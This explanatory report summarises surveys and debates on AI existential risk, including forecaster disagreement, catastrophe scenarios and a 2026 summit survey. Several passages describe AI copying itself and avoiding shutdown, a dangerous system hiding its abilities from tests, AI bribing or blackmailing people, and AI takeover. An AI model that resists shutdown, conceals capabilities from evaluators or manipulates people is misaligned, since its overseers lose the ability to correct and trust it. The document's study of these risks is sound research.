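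Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates. Both estimates could be too high, because people have little practice with very small probabilities, and members of the public changed their answers enormously in the experiment with odds. Both could also be too low if the world is changing in ways that neither group foresaw. Someone who trusted the groups equally would still have to decide how to combine their estimates. The ordinary average of 3% and 0.38% is about 1.7%, while the geometric mean, which treats a doubling and a halving as equal steps, is about 1.1%.

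Karger recommends checking whether a decision would change if one group's figure replaced the other's. Clancy used the XPT's forecasts to estimate whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers, and got very different results depending on which group he relied on. The forecasts can't settle a decision that changes in this way. But both groups chose AI on the narrower question of how to spend another $10,000 on reducing these risks.

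## Why do sceptical and concerned forecasters disagree?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk to find out why they disagreed. The XPT had left this unclear, partly because its participants had dozens of other questions to answer. The new project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to describe each other's views fairly and then look for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the two sides the sceptics and the concerned.

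### Two groups of eleven

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 in the XPT, and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then through a wider search.

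The project lasted eight weeks, during which the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. This made the project a better test of whether sceptics would change their minds than of whether concerned participants would.

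The main question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse so severe that, for a million years, the population stayed below 1 million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

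Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the debate was probably not the main reason. Three of the six attributed the change to the attention AI risk had started getting from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Another still thought AI would probably end human control, but went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to an AI takeover that leaves people alive, which the project doesn't count as an existential catastrophe.

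Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. One reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out the concerned group's argument that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. People can also summarise an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, so the matching lists are only moderate evidence that the two sides understood each other.

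### How to measure a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's estimate of the risk. Staff and participants came up with about 250 candidates. Participants then made forecasts on the most promising ones, nearly all about events before 2030. For each event, they gave the probability that it would happen and their estimate of the main risk if it did. These answers and their original estimate determine what their estimate should be if the event doesn't happen.

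Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. They give some event a 20% chance, and would raise their estimate to 30% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The simplest way to score the question is by the average size of the change:

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic score instead, because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. If p is the old estimate and q the new one, the score for a change is

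q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With base-10 logarithms, this is 0.067 if the event happens and 0.007 if it doesn't. Weighting these values by the probability of each outcome gives the question a score of about 0.019. The maximum score for the same person is 0.141, which a crystal ball that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would get, so the question scores about 14% of the maximum.

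The score favours questions that have a reasonable chance of changing someone's mind. If an event would raise the same person's estimate to 60% but had only a 1% chance of happening, it would be worth about 2% of the maximum. An event that wouldn't change the estimate at all scores zero. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, a sceptic, whose estimate would be 3% with or without a wave of deadly and expensive AI cyberattacks. (All the participants' names are aliases.)

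### The strongest cruxes before 2030

The table shows median answers for some of the highest-scoring questions, plus one about mathematics. The last two columns give each question's score as a percentage of the maximum.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Score: concerned | Score: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
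| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree on a solution in theory | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
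| Top superforecasters think technology that could cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0% |

Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. This is reasonable, since people whose judgement they trust would presumably have seen good evidence. But questions about such changes are less useful for understanding the dispute, because they don't specify what that evidence would be.

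The METR question did the most to bring the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues looked at all 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. This question, in its long or short version, was the strongest crux for 49 pairs, and no other question was the strongest for more than seven.

The pair with the median result on this question were Blake, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so the gap between them would grow from 22.7 percentage points to about 30.3. If METR didn't find them, Yael would go down to 19.4%, and the gap would shrink to about 19.2. Combining their forecasts gives the first outcome a chance of about 22%, so the expected gap is

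0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

Learning the answer to this question would therefore be expected to close only about 1 point of the gap, or about 5% on the logarithmic scale. Most of that narrowing would come from concerned participants worrying less if several more years pass without these abilities appearing.

Several questions together might explain more of the gap, but Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about combinations. The sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect those estimates to rise. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, see more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already adds up to 0.1%. Poor wording may also have made some questions less informative. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with different goals would all seek power, but a question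 about published demonstrations of this had a median score of zero in both groups. One concerned participant said that such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

The mathematics question was a weak crux for both groups. The sceptics thought such a solution more likely than the concerned participants did, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate if one were found, and the concerned participants would change theirs very little.

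### The same news, opposite conclusions

Even people in the same group disagreed about what some events would mean. If METR found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, five concerned participants would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points, but Ume's would fall from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system with these abilities would be unlikely to reveal them in a test, so a system that revealed them would probably be safe.

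The concerned participants also disagreed about how a year of economic growth above 15% by 2070 would affect the risk. Six of the eleven thought it would lower the risk and five thought it would raise it, so they were worried about different sequences of events despite seeming to be on the same side. Their median probability of such growth was 43%, compared with 2% for the sceptics. Vincent thought it would be a sign of AI powerful enough to be dangerous, and he would put the risk at 60% with such growth and about 14% without it. Stella would put the risk at 1% with such growth and about 20% without it. The question excluded growth produced by AI outside human control, so she thought a boom would show that people had learnt to control very powerful systems.

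### Beyond 2100 and beyond extinction

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and very low well-being, defined as a score below 4 out of 10 in the median country. (The median country scored about 5.7 in 2020–2022.) The table shows how the gap changes as the question becomes broader and the period longer.

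| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| Death of over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the wider set by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 5 | 27 |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Most of the fall in the ratio between the two groups' estimates comes from broadening the definition rather than extending the period. Including less extreme outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline cuts the ratio from 167 to 5, although the gap in percentage points grows. That gap narrows only when the deadline is extended, because the groups expect such outcomes at different times. The concerned participants gave a 35% chance before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% in the eight centuries after that. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12%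 and 20% for the same periods.

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presents this as a sign that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. That is correct, but the two groups may have different catastrophes in mind. For the period up to 2100, the institute asked about each outcome separately, which the XPT had not done.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
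|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being that people did not intend | 1% | 2.5% |

Deliberate misuse makes up about 3% of the concerned group's extinction risk but about half of the sceptics'. The sceptics also thought misuse was twice as likely to make life miserable, for example through a global surveillance state. These shares are approximate and may not describe any one person, because they come from medians of separate answers. Still, they suggest that the groups disagree about how a disaster would happen as well as how likely it is. The concerned participants mostly fear AI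 systems acting against people, while the sceptics are less worried overall and much of their worry is about people misusing AI.

The two groups also had different expectations if things go well. The concerned participants gave a 38% chance to a future with powerful AI and very high well-being, while the sceptics gave it 13.5% and put more weight on a future much like the present.

The dispute is partly about timing and definitions, and neither group thinks AI is certain to be harmless. But they still disagree about whether AI is likely to kill everyone this century. The long-run figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because the institute didn't break down the risk after 2100 by outcome, and nobody has shown that people can forecast events centuries away.

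### Powerful AI without a takeover

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the groups disagreed about when AI would have as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

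The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might be the hardest to automate, as with self-driving cars. Robots might improve much more slowly than software, which would limit AI's control over physical resources. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The sceptics put the chance of this at 20%, and the concerned participants put it at 4%. Concerned participants replied that AI could speed up its own development, and that it wouldn't need robots if it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

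The groups also disagreed about whether an AI's goals would lead it to kill everyone. Sceptics argued that only a few of the many possible goals would require this, and that violence is risky and uses up resources. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but don't hunt down every last one. Concerned participants thought a wide range of goals could lead to extinction, because humans might compete with an AI for resources or build a rival to it.

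### Which claim is extraordinary?

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that some of the disagreement wasn't specifically about AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that AI would soon wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, since the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought it was extraordinary to claim that people could live safely alongside something much more intelligent, since the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

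Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that the two groups also multiplied different probabilities. Sceptics used the chances of the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants used the chances of the things that would have to go right for it to survive. With four independent conditions that each have a 70% chance, the risk of extinction is 24% (0.7⁴) if extinction requires all four, but 76% if survival requires all four.

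In one call, Blake argued that the world is too complex for theories about AI to play out as expected. Wesley, a concerned participant, asked why this should make people safer, since unexpected outcomes can also be bad. Blake suspected that safeguards would be haphazard and only partly effective, yet estimated the risk at about one in a thousand, which Wesley couldn't understand. Complexity is a good reason to doubt a detailed story about extinction but, as Wesley suggested, it doesn't justify such a low estimate by itself. Sceptics also have to assume that humanity's record of coping with new technologies will apply to AI, which the concerned participants doubted.

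The forecasters disagreed partly about how people would respond to danger. James, a sceptic, compared society to an immune system that reacts to early harm. He also admitted that his estimate was low partly because safety researchers' estimates were high, since worried people are more likely to prevent a disaster. Riley, from the concerned group, answered that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems.

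Readers of the institute's summary questioned whether the groups had different worldviews. One suggested that concerned participants might be engaging in special pleading if they trust long theoretical arguments only about AI. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why, while those who expect continuity can point to history. The second reader's point seems a better explanation than a general taste for theory, but the institute could test both by asking the same people about other subjects.

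One commenter also argued that if the case for concern can't persuade forecasters with excellent records, it probably isn't good enough. Their records deserve some weight, but most of the evidence for forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In the XPT, superforecasters also underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.

### What 22 people can show

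The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. Only four of the 22 began with an estimate between 1% and 10%, although the median answers in ESPAI and among the XPT's AI specialists fall in or at the edge of that range. A larger group of people with such estimates might have different cruxes.

With only eleven people on each side, the exact ranking of the cruxes is unreliable. Rosenberg and colleagues tested the ranking by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven at random from the original participants, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once. The concerned group's top few questions usually stayed near the top, but much of the sceptics' ranking was noise.

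Some answers also changed when participants had more time. One question asked about two AI disasters before 2030, the second deadlier or more expensive than the first. When participants spent about ten minutes on it, the concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe if both happened was 37%, above their original estimate. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, below their original estimate, perhaps because they had thought more about how governments would react. Slightly different people answered each time, which may also have contributed.

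*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal Risk Analysis, reports the same study, not a repeat of it. The pilot survey by METR and the institute found a similar gap over extreme events, but it didn't put opponents through weeks of structured debate. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises of podcast debates about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. This can help locate a disagreement, but it doesn't measure how much a new fact would change anyone's estimate.

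The institute's much larger LEAP panel would be a good place to ask the strongest questions again. Its members weren't chosen for holding opposite views on AI risk, so their answers would show whether the METR question also matters to people whose views fall between the two camps.

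## Do people who work on AI safety agree on the route to catastrophe?

People who work on AI safety give some of the highest headline estimates, but those surveyed in August 2020 did not clearly favour any one route to catastrophe. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 of them how an AI catastrophe would most likely come about, and 75 replied. Safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a high headline estimate and short timelines, but they were not asked to compare the routes.

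### Assuming the worst has happened

The 2020 survey went to safety and governance researchers at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, and to some independent researchers. The response rate was 56%, compared with 15% for ESPAI. The team published a short version of the results, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, in June 2021.

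Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely it was that each of five scenarios was responsible. A sixth option covered all other scenarios. This assumption separates people's views on the route from their views on the overall risk, because

P(catastrophe by a given route) = P(catastrophe) × P(that route, given a catastrophe).

Separating the likelihood of a catastrophe from its cause matters because safety researchers differ enormously on the likelihood. Astral Codex Ten, which describes the survey's unpublished full paper, reports a median estimate of about 10% for an AI catastrophe, with individual estimates from 0.1% to 100%. Suppose the people at the two extremes both think misuse would cause a fifth of catastrophes. If asked for the chance of a catastrophe from misuse, they would answer 0.02% and 20%, and would seem to disagree by a factor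 of 1,000. If asked the survey's question, which is how likely misuse is to be the cause given that a catastrophe happens, both would answer 20%.

The question is also a way to find disagreements between experts who give the same total estimate. In the invented example, experts A and B both put the total risk at 10%. Given a catastrophe, A would assign an 80% probability to misaligned AI as the cause, and B only 10%.

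The five scenarios were:

- **"Superintelligence"**: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world.
- **Influence-seeking AI**: training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence, and once they are capable enough, people go extinct or permanently lose all say over the future.
- **Easy-to-measure goals**: AI systems pursue targets such as fewer reported crimes instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
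- **War**: developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans, or make one catastrophic.
- **Misuse**: people deliberately use AI in a way that causes a catastrophe, outside a war of that kind.

The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI. Authoritarian control was not a separate scenario, so a permanent dictatorship would presumably have counted as misuse.

### No clear favourite

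The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". Such similar medians could mean that most people considered the five scenarios about equally likely, or that they favoured different ones and their differences cancelled out.

The individual answers support the second explanation. About half of respondents gave 5% or less to at least two scenarios, yet every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ranged from 5% to 20%, and the answers for the other options were at least as spread out.

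The medians also show that no scenario was most respondents' first choice. Anyone who divides 100% among six options must give the top one at least 16.7%, so if most respondents had put misuse first, for example, its median would have been at least 16.7%. None of the five scenarios had a median above 12.5%. So these researchers don't agree on the ranking, at least when the routes are divided this finely.

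They weren't split into rival camps either. If a sixth of respondents had been certain of each option, the average answer would have been about 28 percentage points from the mean:

(1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) ≈ 28.

The actual figure for "Superintelligence" was 13 points, and the figures for all six options were between 9 and 18. Most people apparently leaned towards some scenarios without ruling out the rest.

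They also had little confidence in their answers. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 6 ("completely certain"). Some of the spread may therefore reflect rough guesses rather than firm disagreement. Asking them again a month later would have helped to distinguish the two, since people with settled views would give similar answers both times.

Profession explains only a little of the disagreement. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while people in technical work worried more about AI systems optimising for the wrong thing. The figures were roughly 10% and 15%, a small difference compared with the spread of individual answers. People may notice the dangers closest to their work, or they may have chosen their work because of the danger that worried them most.

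### Broader categories, more agreement

Respondents seem much more united if the three scenarios about misaligned AI count as one. The median respondent gave these a total of 50%, so at least half thought misaligned AI was at least as likely to be the cause as everything else combined. As described earlier, people appear to agree more when the categories are broad.

Whether to group the three scenarios into one broad category depends on the decision being made. Someone deciding whether to fund alignment research at all can reasonably do so. But the differences matter when choosing safeguards, because a test that catches a single system before it becomes dangerous might do little to stop people from gradually losing influence to thousands of systems that each seem to work well.

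DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022) is good evidence that researchers who worry about misalignment agree more about the route to catastrophe than their arguments suggest. The company's AGI safety team reviewed published accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and sorted them by technical cause and path to disaster. The team concluded that many of the accounts make similar arguments, and some of its members settled on a version they all found plausible. But the review only covered misalignment, and didn't compare it with other routes such as misuse or war. Google DeepMind's safety research also covers other dangers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), the company's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two.

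The survey's headline estimate of about 10% covered every kind of existential catastrophe due to AI, including those from war and misuse and those with survivors. Astral Codex Ten instead reads it as the chance that most people who work on aligning AI give to human extinction from unaligned AI. If the combined 50% means that about half of the estimate refers to misaligned AI, the typical estimate for that route was nearer 5%, and the estimate for extinction by that route was lower still.

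In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the classic scenario, "Superintelligence", since they started working in the field. The survey team warns that these respondents may have come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first, rather than finding "Superintelligence" less plausible.

### What "other" could include

"Other scenarios" had the highest median of the six options, but this doesn't mean respondents agreed on a scenario. Two people could both give it 20% because they had unrelated disasters in mind, or because they doubted that anyone had thought of every possibility. Some respondents described their scenarios, most of which had never appeared in a public write-up.

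The survey's definition of a catastrophe may also have added to this category, because it covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Strictly, that includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented if anyone had built it, which fits none of the five scenarios. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases. The survey team had meant to include them and admitted that the instructions should have been clearer, but doubted that many respondents had thought about such cases.

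Later interviews, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, give a better idea of how varied the alternatives are. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) asked 17 safety experts to describe what they thought was the most likely way AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it.

Alex Turner argued that language models usually understand what people want from a short request, unlike the literal-minded genies in older arguments about AI. Turner thought an AI might still take over, but only because a human had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and was more worried about extreme, permanent inequality, at around 5%. If those outcomes don't overlap, they add up to 6%, close to ESPAI's median of 5%, but AI takeover, the danger most people associate with such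 a number, makes up only a sixth of Belrose's total.

Others described slower disasters. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that don't reliably follow social and legal rules would spread through banking and the law, until people stopped trusting these institutions and the economy collapsed. Daniel Filan imagined a machine economy that no longer needs people and leaves them with something like a wildlife reserve. Four experts doubted that any simple story could describe what would happen, and Richard Ngo expected misalignment and misuse to become harder to tell apart.

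McLean warns that the interviews didn't cover every topic with every expert, so more than seven may accept the takeover story. Nobody from MIRI was available, and people there would probably have accepted it too. The interviews therefore can't show how common each view is, only that experienced people in the field hold very different ones.

### Safety leaders in 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small, invitation-only event for people who lead work on existential risk. Before the 2026 summit, attendees answered questions about risk, timelines and priorities, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. The table shows their estimates, though only 48 people answered the last question.

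| Question | Median | Middle half | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year by which AGI has a 25% chance of existing | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |

At least half of the risk estimates are within a factor of two of the 25% median, so the group passes the test of numerical agreement that AI researchers in general failed. But the test is easier for a group with a high median, since no estimate can exceed 100%, which is only four times this group's median. Nine of the 59 leaders put the risk at 70% or above, while a quarter put it at 14% or below. They agree that the risk is substantial, but not on whether catastrophe is more likely than survival.

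They agree far more about when AGI will arrive. Half of them chose a year between 2031 and 2036 for AGI, defined as machines that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. ESPAI's respondents, who answered more than two years earlier, gave 2116 for a similar but stricter standard, the automation of every occupation.

Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give slightly higher risk estimates. The correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Most of the disagreement must have other sources, such as differing views on alignment or on how governments will respond.

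The survey had no separate questions about the probabilities of extinction and disempowerment, or of different routes to either. Comments from individual attendees suggest they had different futures in mind. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a world as disempowered if human preferences still had a major influence on it. A third thought full extinction would be hard to bring about, and attributed most of the risk to later effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

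### More work on human takeover

The summit survey came closest to comparing routes when respondents rated whether each danger should get more or fewer resources than it does now, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

Attendees agreed most about AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 attendees wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned strongly towards less.

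This doesn't mean that attendees consider human takeover the more likely danger. Suppose someone gives misaligned takeover a 20% chance and human takeover a 5% chance, but 90 of every 100 researchers in the field already work on the first and two work on the second. That person could sensibly want the next researcher to work on human takeover. At least one attendee said they had answered mainly according to which problems were most neglected. The question was also ambiguous, because some people may have imagined a fixed budget, where any increase requires a cut elsewhere, while others may have imagined a growing one.

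Even so, the result suggests that a high risk estimate no longer means someone fears only rogue AI. A would-be dictator needs AI that obeys, so people who fear that humans will use AI to seize power could see it as what Field calls a "controllable tool" and still be very worried.

In memos written for the summit, attendees disagreed about how serious misalignment is today. Some argued that alignment could be solvable and that developers had already reduced many of the worrying behaviours in current models. Others argued that today's models are misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's survival if the models were more capable. Even if two people on opposite sides both put the total risk at 25%, they would divide it very differently between misaligned AI and human takeover.

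### Has the field moved towards one scenario?

The two surveys can't settle this, because none of their questions match. The 2020 survey asked for the share of catastrophes that each route would cause, while the 2026 survey asked where extra effort should go.

The headline estimates are also hard to compare. The median rose from about 10% to 25%, but the two surveys asked different questions of different people, so the rise can't show whether safety researchers became more worried. The earlier question concerned catastrophes due to AI at any time, while the later one had a deadline of 2100 and didn't mention AI as the cause. The first survey went to staff at a range of research organisations, and the second went to people at a single event. Some increase in worry would be unsurprising, since AI has advanced a lot since 2020.

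The evidence is stronger that the field's attention has shifted. In 2020, the survey team based its five scenarios on the ones most prominent in earlier discussions, and authoritarian control wasn't among them. By 2026, human takeover had its own category and drew more support for extra work than misaligned AI did. The interest extends beyond the summit. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 272 experts gave five risks, including the centralisation of power, more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, even with practical safeguards in place. "Catastrophic" must have meant something much milder than extinction, because all 24 risks scored above 5%.

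The available evidence suggests that safety researchers remain divided over the route to catastrophe. Misaligned AI was their largest shared concern in 2020, and the evidence includes no comparable measurement since then. Human takeover has received more attention, but that doesn't mean researchers agree it is the main danger.

### Invitations and shared reading

The summit result of 43 out of 59 is also weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. The organisers invited people who work on existential risk, and a critic of the survey estimated that they represented only about 30% of thinking on the subject. The critic also objected that some attendees took the survey after widely read memos, some of them recommended by the organisers, had argued for more work on human takeover.

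The organisers accepted that shared reading had probably influenced some answers, but thought the critic exaggerated the effect. They had recommended some memos at first, then ranked them by attendees' votes, and memos about the risks from aligned AI were popular. They also believed many people had completed the survey before reading the memos, though they lacked full data on this. If the software recorded when each person opened the memos and submitted the survey, the organisers could compare answers given before and after reading.

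Popularity among attendees is a weak defence, because people who already share a view will vote for memos that express it. The attendees may also have influenced one another for years before the summit, and many of them probably read the same authors. Shared influences make a group's average less informative than an average of the same number of independent answers. If the correlation between any two attendees' errors were 0.2, the 59 answers would be about as informative as five independent ones, since 59/(1 + 58 × 0.2) ≈ 4.7.

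The people invited were like-minded and were given the same reading, which should have brought their answers closer together, yet their risk estimates still ranged from 5% to 95%. People who write about AI risk for a living probably disagree at least as much.
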